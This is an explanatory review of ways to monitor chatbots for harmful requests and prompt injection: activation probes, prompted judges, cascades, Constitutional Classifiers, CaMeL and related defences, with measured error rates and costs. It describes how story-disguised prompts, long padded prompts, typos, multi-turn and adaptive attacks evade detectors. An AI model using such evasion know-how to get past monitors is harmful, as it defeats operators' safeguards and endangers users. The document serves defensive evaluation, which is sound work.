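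The drawback of a prompted judge is its cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that a judge as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of the service. They also found that rewording the judge's instruction did not help much. None of the eight alternatives they wrote lowered both the false positive rate and the miss rate, and most lowered one but raised the other.

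### Activation probes

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's activations, or internal states, and in a medium-sized model each may contain about 4,000 numbers. To build a probe, developers run labelled examples through the model and train one weight for each position in the list. For a prompt of n tokens, the simplest version, the mean-pooled linear probe, computes

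score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers for token j, w is the list of weights, and w·xⱼ means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The monitor adds a constant, converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that value exceeds a threshold. The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so this arithmetic is the only extra computation.

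*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software for running probes on a live service. An inline probe can stop the reply before the next token, while an asynchronous one records its results without causing any delay. An inline probe delays each token by roughly the number of states it reads multiplied by the time needed to copy and evaluate one. For example, a probe that reads three layers at 0.15 milliseconds each adds 0.45 milliseconds per token, or 135 milliseconds over a 300-token reply. A probe can also raise a flag while the model is still processing the request, before it starts to reply.

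Busy servers process many users' requests in one batch, so a slow probe can hold up the whole batch. Khatri's software lets the operator set a time limit and choose whether the reply continues or stops when a probe exceeds it. Letting the reply continue keeps the service running but leaves a gap in the monitoring, while stopping it cuts off a user who may have done nothing wrong.

Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained probes on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and reached an average AUROC of 0.982 on twelve small models. Other people had removed the refusal mechanism from four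 of these models, and the probes worked almost equally well on those. A model's activations can therefore show that a request is harmful even when the model answers it, which is when a monitor would be useful.

Activations may not contain much information that the transcript lacks. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect whether a user's hint or a prompt injection had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read activations from the original run. Others read activations from a rerun in which the researchers had reworded the conversation, changed its format or added an instruction. The original activations gave the best results, but they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. They helped more when rewording the input changed what the model did. This suggests that the main advantage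 of probes is that they take little compute.

### A short harmful passage in a long prompt

A probe that averages its token scores can miss a prompt when only a small part of it is harmful. Suppose the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0, harmful tokens score 5 and ordinary tokens score −1. A request with 20 harmful tokens and 30 ordinary ones averages (100 − 30)/50 = 1.4, and the probe flags it. If the user pastes the same 20 harmful tokens into a document of 980 ordinary tokens, the average falls to (100 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88, and the probe misses it.

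Using the highest token score instead of the average solves this, but in a long harmless document, one of the many tokens may get a high score by accident. A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest average. In the last row of the table, a harmless document contains one stray token with a score of 4.

| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens |
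|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 harmful tokens among 50 | 1.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 harmful tokens among 1,000 | −0.88 | 5 | 5 |
| No harmful tokens among 1,000, one stray | −0.995 | 4 | −0.5 |

Only the window method gets all three right. It would fail if the harmful passage were much shorter than the window, or if harmless text scored high for ten tokens in a row.

Kramár and colleagues observed both missed attacks and false alarms on real prompts, some of them around 900,000 tokens long. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts. Their MultiMax probes score each token in several ways, take the highest score of each kind and add these together. One version, which scores tokens in twenty ways, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts. The probe they selected for further experiments uses weighted averages over windows of ten tokens. It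 missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

These figures come from a January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They looked for requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, a field they chose partly because such requests are hard to identify. A request to find the weak point in a piece of code may come from an attacker or from the programmer who has to fix it, and both resemble ordinary coding questions. The study covers only users' messages, so it does not measure whether a probe could catch harm developing in a reply.

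Many studies train and test a detector on prompts from the same source, which makes detection easier than it will be in real use. Kramár and colleagues instead trained their probes mostly on short prompts, chose thresholds on a second set and tested on prompts that differed from both. For example, they took ordinary traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing. The training data for the probes in the table below contained no long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as the prompted judge.

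| Test prompts | Linear probe with averaging | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **False positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Miss rate** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
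| Attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe roughly matches the judge on short attacks and does better on long prompts and published jailbreaks. It does much worse when an attack develops over several turns. Its training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks among about 3,200 examples, which may explain part of the gap. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) finds that for some concepts, training on one kind of example nearly covers the other kinds, but for other concepts developers have to generate every kind.

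The last row comes closest to showing what monitors add to built-in defences. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each attack as part of a story, and used an automatic judge to check that the result still drew a harmful response, meaning that refusal training had not been enough. The probe caught 58% of these prompts and the prompted judge caught 79%, so either would have helped considerably without being a reliable barrier.

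Kramár and colleagues ranked the detectors by a single weighted error figure. A percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks, because nearly all real users are harmless. The judge's weighted error was 2.04%, and the selected probe's was 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the judge's cost. An operator who cared more about missed attacks would need different weights and might prefer a different detector. Kramár and colleagues also trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. They found no significant difference between the leading designs, so the ranking among the best probes is uncertain.

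Training directly on long prompts produced a slightly better probe, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but was 22 times as expensive. Google has since used the study's findings to put probes into Gemini. The error rates in the table are for the test sets, not that deployment.

### Paying for a second opinion only when in doubt

An operator does not have to choose between the probe and the judge. In a cascade, the probe checks every prompt and the language model checks only the doubtful ones. The rule of Kramár and colleagues needs two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

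- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, allow the prompt.
- If it is between τ₁ and τ₂, let the language model decide.
- If it is at or above τ₂, flag the prompt.

A cascade's average compute per prompt is the probe's compute plus d times the language model's, where d is the share of prompts in the middle band. Suppose the language model uses 1 unit of compute per check and the probe uses 0.0001. Checking 10,000 prompts with the language model alone takes 10,000 units. If a cascade defers 8% of them to the language model, the probe uses 1 unit and the language model 800, for a total of 801, about a twelfth as much. This assumes that the deferred prompts are not longer than average, since longer prompts take more compute to check.

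In the Gemini tests, deferring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues report the saving inconsistently. Elsewhere they say about 3% of cases are deferred at this setting, which would cost 301 units in the example, and they summarise the cost as roughly one-fiftieth of the language model's. The reduction in error is less certain than the saving, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

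The cascade gives better results when it consults the language model less often, even though the language model is the better detector, because the two detectors make different mistakes. The language model misses some published jailbreaks that the probe scores very high, and the cascade flags those without consulting it. Beyond a certain point, deferring more cases replaces correct verdicts from the probe with wrong ones from the language model, and the total error rises.

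The cascade misses any attack that the probe scores below τ₁, because the language model never receives it. If 4% of attacks score that low, the cascade misses at least 4%, however good its second stage is. Lowering τ₁ reduces this risk but sends more harmless prompts to the language model, which uses more compute. Anthropic also uses a cascade in its jailbreak defence, Constitutional Classifiers++.

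### Borrowing the chatbot's draft module

Probes that score each token separately can also miss meaning that depends on how the parts of a passage relate to one another. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, August 2026) avoids this limitation by using the draft module that many chatbots already have for speculative decoding. This small module guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks several guesses at once, which speeds up the reply. To make its guesses, the module processes the whole conversation, and the server keeps the intermediate results in memory.

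At the end of the conversation, where the chatbot's draft module would normally receive the next token, the monitor inserts an artificial token, a list of numbers learned in training. The module processes this token together with the stored results for the conversation, and a linear classifier turns the module's output into a verdict. Training changes only the artificial token and the classifier, about 8,000 numbers for a model with 9 billion parameters. The monitor can repeat the step with more artificial tokens, and it then discards its intermediate results so that they don't affect the reply.

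Zhang and his co-authors compared probes that read the states of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. They first hid personal data in documents of about 2,000 tokens. A probe that used the average state of each document classified 72% of 100 test documents correctly, while MultiMax and the speculative probe classified all of them correctly. The detectors' scores were closer together on a harder task, recognising unsafe prompts in several languages.

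| Detector | Accuracy on unsafe prompts |
|---|---:|
| Probe on the last token | 75.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 77.8% |
| Speculative probe, one artificial token | 76.2% |
| Speculative probe, five artificial tokens | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 78.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 67.3% |

The test had only 500 prompts, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The probes also had an advantage over the last three detectors because they had trained on 10,000 prompts from the same collection as the test. On WildGuardMix, a collection the probes had not trained on, MultiMax for the 9-billion-parameter model fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, whereas the speculative probe with two artificial tokens stayed at about 79%. This result is better evidence for the method than the table, although it comes from one model and one change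 of collection.

Zhang and colleagues compare how the computation each method needs grows with the length of the prompt. MultiMax passes every token through a small network, so its computation is proportional to n × d × 100, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each list of activations. The speculative probe needs about d² + n × d. For 2,000 tokens and d = 4,096, the formulas give roughly 820 million for MultiMax and 25 million for the speculative probe. They leave out constant factors, so the ratio of actual running times may be quite different. The speculative probe also needs thousands of labelled examples per task and a good draft module. On MiniCPM4.1, whose draft module received much less training, the probes reached only about 65% on unsafe prompts.

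### A high AUROC with few detections

A detector's AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose every attack scores higher than 940 out of 1,000 harmless prompts but lower than the other 60. The AUROC is high, at 0.94. But an operator who accepts a false positive rate of 1% has to set the threshold so high that only ten harmless prompts exceed it. The monitor would then catch none of the attacks, whereas it would catch all of them at a false positive rate of 7%.

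Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found cases very much like this one. Their November study tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on twelve families of jailbreak. For one detector, MTK, and a family that adds a machine-generated string to the request, the AUROC on the model Llama-2 was 0.942. It caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. The averages over all twelve families show the same pattern less dramatically:

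| Detector and model | AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false positives | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |

The 41.6% in the second row was the best result at 1% for any of the four detectors on any model. MTK has the highest AUROC in the table but one of the lowest detection rates. All four models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates may not carry over to current models, but the arithmetic behind the gap between AUROC and detection rate still applies.

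Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a popular service, since it wrongly flags 10,000 of every million harmless prompts. Operators cannot set the rate directly. They choose a threshold that 1% or 5% of a sample of harmless prompts exceeds, and hope that real users' prompts resemble the sample. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% rate using Dolly, a tidy public collection of instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, MTK's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. When they recalibrated on real prompts, the false positive rate fell to about the intended 5%, but the detectors also caught fewer attacks. The linear probe on Llama-2 caught 70.5% of attacks, down from 95.4%.

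Two other studies support reporting detection at a fixed, low false positive rate. Llorente-Saguer found that a publicly available 9-billion-parameter guard model had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each prompt. A linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

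The probe in that experiment read only the last token of the user's message, and a typing error distorts the activations mainly within the next ten tokens or so. David and colleagues therefore had the model process a short fixed text after the message and moved the probe to the end of that text, which recovered 95% of the loss. Users never receive the added text, so the fix has little downside. AUROC would barely have revealed the weakness.

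Different detectors also miss different families of attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, a simple measure of a text's improbability caught all the attacks with machine-generated strings on three of the four models, even at a 1% false positive rate, but it did poorly on fluent attacks. Combining detectors could therefore help, provided the operator counts the false alarms of the whole combination.

### New attacks and real frequencies

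A fixed set of prompts works well for comparing detectors, because each one faces the same cases and researchers can measure both errors and cost. It is less useful for predicting how detectors will handle attacks that nobody has written yet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. The best guard overall, Qwen3Guard, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The gap was just 6.5 percentage points for one of IBM's Granite Guardian models.

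One explanation is that the guards were trained on the public prompts or similar ones. However, Young's new prompts were also of a different kind, as many presented a harmful request as business or research, and some of these may be inherently hard to judge. With 145 prompts, the experiment cannot separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. It does show that a ranking on public prompts may not hold on others, which matters to operators because attackers can read the same public collections.

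Most of these tests also count attack prompts rather than security failures. Tehabsim and colleagues hand-checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and found that only three contained help someone could act on. Flagging the prompts behind the other 37 replies counts as catching attacks, but it may prevent very little harm.

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic. Half of the prompts in *Speculative Probing*'s safety test were unsafe, which leaves about 250 harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag two or three of them, too few to distinguish that rate from 2%. The Gemini study used over 33,000 ordinary short prompts, enough to measure such rates well, but only 812 long ones. The selected probe wrongly flagged ten of the long prompts (1.23%), so its true false positive rate on similar prompts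 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.3%.

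## Experiments comparing built-in protection with added monitoring

To measure how much a monitor adds to a chatbot that already refuses many attacks, researchers have to run the same attacks with and without the monitor and count how many succeed. The monitor's score on a test collection is not enough to establish this. Researchers can also redesign the chatbot so that a successful attack achieves less, and compare the result with monitoring. The most thorough experiment with a monitor concerns jailbreaks, while most tests of redesigned chatbots concern prompt injection.

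### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two guard models at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. One classifier reads the user's input. The other reads the reply as the chatbot writes it and, like Lenin and colleagues' guard, can stop a harmful answer partway through.

Training starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote questions on each subject, with harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent further attacks, and added harmless conversations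 to limit false alarms. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new data.

In the main automated test, classifiers built from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5% with the classifiers. All the attempts were meant to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak collection. The gain might therefore be smaller elsewhere, but it is far too large for these choices to explain all of it.

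In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a different system, an earlier prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without refusal training provides, though nine reached that level on more than six questions. One report seemed to succeed completely because of an error in the surrounding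 software, which released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The successful defence against people and the low refusal rate belong to different versions of the monitor:

| Version | Subjects | Test | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | An estimated 4,720 hours of attacks by people | About 44% of conversations |
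| Improved | The same | A sample of those people's prompts | False positives on about 1.74% |
| Improved | Chemical weapons | 5,681 automated attempts | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

Everyone in the programme attacked the guarded model, so their failure to break it does not show how much the classifiers contributed. Sharma and colleagues therefore reran a tenth of the prompts on several versions of the chatbot. A model without refusal training or classifiers gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the prototype's input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. They were also trying to avoid refusals from the start, so refusal training may do much more against people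 who ask directly.

### Whether both layers miss the same attacks

The argument for adding a monitor rests on the premise that built-in defences let through attacks that matter. Sharma and colleagues' results support this premise for jailbreaks, but whether it holds for prompt injection depends on the model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard injection succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, which leaves a monitor very little to catch.

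The monitor must also catch a good share of the attacks that get through. A low overall miss rate does not guarantee this, because most of the attacks it catches may be ones that the chatbot would have refused anyway. Suppose that the built-in defence and the monitor each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the calculation becomes

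share that both miss = 0.10 × 0.10 + ρ × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. For 1,000 attacks, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both miss | 10 | 55 |
| Only the built-in defence misses | 90 | 45 |
| Only the monitor misses | 90 | 45 |
| Neither misses | 810 | 855 |

Without a monitor, 100 attacks succeed. A monitor with an overall miss rate of 10% reduces this to 10 if its misses are independent of the built-in protection's misses, but only to 55 if they are correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the monitor would stop none of the 100 attacks.

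An operator therefore needs to know the monitor's miss rate among attacks that have already beaten the built-in defences. Sharma and colleagues' results give a rough figure. In their human test, about 4% (0.5 out of 14) of the prompts that got past refusal training also got past both classifiers. In the automated test, the share was below 6%. In the Gemini tests in the previous section, however, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks disguised as stories, which had already got past refusal training, compared with about 9% of short attacks. This gap would be expected if disguises that get past refusal training also tend to get past the monitor, though the story format may be harder for other reasons.

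The layers should miss fewer of the same attacks when they work from different information. A disguised question may get past both the chatbot's built-in protection and an input classifier, but an output classifier can still detect forbidden instructions in the reply. The same arithmetic applies to detectors within one monitor, such as the probes and two-stage classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

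The harm that the monitor prevents must also outweigh its false alarms, delay and computation. An extra 0.38% of refusals seems acceptable if it keeps chemical weapons out of reach, but it might not be justified to prevent a few mistaken refunds. The operator must also be unable to get the same protection with fewer drawbacks by changing the chatbot itself. Two obvious changes to try are removing dangerous knowledge from the model and restricting what an attacker can make the application do.

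### Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

No prompt can extract knowledge that a model does not have. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to apply this principle to hacking in its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, while trying to keep its general coding skills.

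Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Both had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved about nine-tenths as many tasks as the uncut one. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The new model is therefore much better at hacking than its predecessor, despite the cuts.

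One likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes the same knowledge as writing or repairing the program. A developer cannot remove all of that knowledge and still sell a coding model. Removal might work better for subjects that depend on a few specialised facts, but Moonshot's test does not cover such subjects.

However, Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that others need to run it on their own computers, by 4 November. Baptista notes that the original developer is then less able to monitor use or update safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without a monitor, so for open models a modest protection inside the model may be more useful than a better one outside it. For a hosted chatbot, the comparison favours monitoring. Sharma and colleagues point out that filtering training data is less flexible than using classifiers, whose rules developers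 can change without retraining the chatbot.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

When an attack aims at actions instead of information, developers can restrict what untrusted text is able to influence. The best-known design of this sort is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a certain file. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

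1. A planning model receives the user's request, but not the file, and writes a short program: read the file, extract the payee and the amount, send the money.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the file.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the text of the file and returns the payee and the amount. It cannot call any tools.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. The tags stay with the data through later steps.
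5. Before the payment, the interpreter compares the tags with the operator's policy, which might require that the payee come from the file the user named.

If an attacker hides a line in the file telling the assistant to forward the user's emails, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends email and the model that reads the line cannot add one. But if the attacker can change the account number on the bill, the payment may still go to the wrong place, because the tag records where the number came from, not whether it is correct.

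The check in step 5 resembles an inline monitor, but the interpreter that runs it also carries out the plan. That makes the interpreter part of the application, so CaMeL as a whole counts as built-in protection.

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that Kekatos and colleagues drew on for their recordings. Debenedetti led the teams that developed both. AgentDojo contains 97 harmless tasks and 949 cases with an attack, according to *AGENTCAP* (2026). The tests record how many of the user's tasks the agent completes and how many attacks achieve their goal. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's results with OpenAI's model o3. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and none of the attacks that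 CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as it did without.

Part of this result may not depend on the tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds that separating the planning model from the quarantined model is generally enough to resist attacks like those in AgentDojo. In a rerun with the policy checks switched on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%), because the restrictions made many of them impossible. An operator who wants the full protection may therefore lose much more than seven percentage points in task completion.

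CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, where an injection would harm the user, but in a customer support chatbot the user may be the attacker. CaMeL does not stop jailbreaks, and it cannot supply an identity check that the developers left out. Even an honest user can undermine it by pasting in a stranger's text, which then counts as part of the trusted request.

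Information can also leak through the steps a program takes. If a program opens a web page only when a private file contains a certain name, the page's owner can learn from the visit that the file contains that name. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated leaks of this general kind, called side channels, in their own system.

### Designs and detectors on the same tasks

Several 2026 studies ran redesigned agents and detectors against the same attacks. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared twelve defences with their own. ToolFence derives a set of permissions from the user's request and compares every tool call with them, including details such as the payee. It asks a separate language model for a decision only when the permissions do not cover a call. Since the agent still makes its own plan, ToolFence is an inline monitor, although one that examines actions and the origin of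 data instead of looking for suspicious text. These are some of the results with Alibaba's model Qwen3-max:

| Protection | Tasks completed without attack, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentLAB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| DataSentinel, a trained detector | 60.1% | 9.2% | 65.1% |
| PromptArmor, a prompted language model | 63.2% | 0.8% | 60.3% |
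| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

On AgentDojo, PromptArmor looks almost as safe as CaMeL and far more useful. But on AgentLAB, which spreads each attack over several records that the agent reads during a long task, PromptArmor let through nearly twice as many attacks as CaMeL, and no defence did well. The ranking of ToolFence above CaMeL deserves some caution because ToolFence's developers ran the comparison. They also report that, on a subset of the tests, ToolFence multiplied running time by 1.63 and CaMeL by 12.95.

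CaMeL reduced task completion by 23 percentage points here, compared with seven in its developers' own test. The choice of model could explain some of the difference, because the planning model has to write a correct program before it has any information from the files. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models they tested.

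AgentDojo even favours CaMeL in one respect. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only 6 of its 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way. They built 60 tasks that all require this and that include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. With the model GPT-4o, the defences did as follows:

| Protection | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
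|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard, a trained detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, a trained detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Progent, rules for each tool call | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, a plan that a model can amend | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because a fixed program could not deal with what the agent found later. PIGuard failed in much the same way because it could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones, so it blocked information the agent needed. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, offered the best balance. It completed 55.0% of tasks when there were no attacks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. Because it is a different model from GPT-4o, its results are only loosely comparable with those in the table.

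An attack success rate of zero is therefore not informative on its own. *The Same Zero* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo's banking tasks, where a filter that hides tools it classifies as irrelevant to the request reduced successful attacks from 4.3% to zero but also reduced completed tasks from 86.6% to 25.0%. Adding stricter instructions to the prompt cut successful attacks to 1.9% with no loss of completed tasks.

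Testing with fixed attacks also makes detectors look better than they are. When Ma and colleagues let a language model revise the attacks based on whether earlier ones had worked, the success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini rose from zero to 28.0%. Against Progent it was 7.7%, compared with 52.4% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also resisted the revised attacks, because rewording an injection does not change where the data came from. Without attacks, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. It did far worse on AgentDyn, where agents have more tools and need more steps.

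These experiments suggest that checking actions is harder to evade than reading text for signs of an attack, whether the application or a separate monitor does the checking. They do not show that redesign works better than monitoring in general, because Progent is also a monitor by the definition used here. It sits between the agent and its tools, and operators can add it without altering the agent.

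*INFUSE* (October 2026) is an exception. It tested two action-based controls, adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, on five models. Neither measurably reduced attacks, but training the model to resist injections did. The agents worked through a command line, which can do almost anything on a computer, so its permissions are hard to make narrow. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations.

Li, Cao and Xiao; Ma and colleagues; and Li, Wen and colleagues tested each defence separately. Their results cannot be used to work out what a detector would add to CaMeL or Progent, because that depends on which attacks each defence misses.

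### Fixing the design first

People who favour fixing the design first can cite the history of computer security. David C draws a comparison with SQL injection, and Narisetty and colleagues add buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In all three cases, the solutions that worked separated data from commands instead of improving the detection of malicious input.

False alarms are another reason to prefer redesign. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that some prompt-injection detectors, at their default thresholds, flagged a fifth of harmless tool results. An agent may read dozens of these in one task, so at that rate most long tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. Removing tools that the chatbot does not need might be a better use of time and money than tuning such a detector.

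The opposing view is that designs always leave gaps, so operators need something to catch what gets through. *The Same Zero* reports a small gap in its own check on tool calls. The check looked at fields with names like "recipient" and "to", but AgentDojo's email tool calls them "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". *Passing the Test You Trained On* notes that detectors are also the easiest defence to adopt, because they require no change to the agent or the model.

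The evidence supports using the chatbot's design as the first protection against unauthorised actions. Restrictions on tools and data remain more effective than monitoring when attackers adapt, and an operator whose chatbot performs a few predictable tasks can avoid most of the loss of usefulness seen in AgentDyn. A text detector could then check the requests that the rules have to allow, provided its false alarms are tolerable.

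When a chatbot gives dangerous help, the harm is in the reply itself, so there is no tool call to restrict. The operator can train the model to refuse, remove knowledge from it or monitor what it writes. Monitoring produced by far the largest measured improvement. Sharma and colleagues also trained a model on attacks that had succeeded against it, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

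## Tests against people who try to get past the monitor

A person whose prompt gets blocked can change it and try again, learning a little from every verdict about what the monitor flags. A fixed test set leaves this out, because its attacks stay the same whether or not the monitor catches them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June, reports both kinds of test. An outside partner sent the model harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 published jailbreaks, and it complied with none of them. Testers from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI, adapted their attacks to the same safeguards. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking.

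Persistence explains part of the gap. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the monitor looks nearly perfect on a fixed test. But the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each block should do better. Tests with live attackers therefore measure how much work it takes to get past the monitor, as well as whether anyone does.

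### How a bounty test works

In a bounty test, a company pays outsiders who get past its defences. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company has run several through HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, including one on classifiers it had not yet deployed. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by a team led by Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, used bounties to compare four monitors. The paper follows up the work of Sharma and colleagues.

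Participants got eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and access to a guarded chatbot. They had to find a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight. To grade the answers, the team first asked a model without safeguards each question. Language models turned its answers into a rubric, a list of the details that a useful answer contains, and checked participants' answers against it. If the unguarded model's answer covered 20 items, for example, a participant's answer had to cover at least 10 to count.

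An attack that reaches this level on more than five of the eight questions is a "high-risk vulnerability". The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign, and participants earned more for answering more questions.

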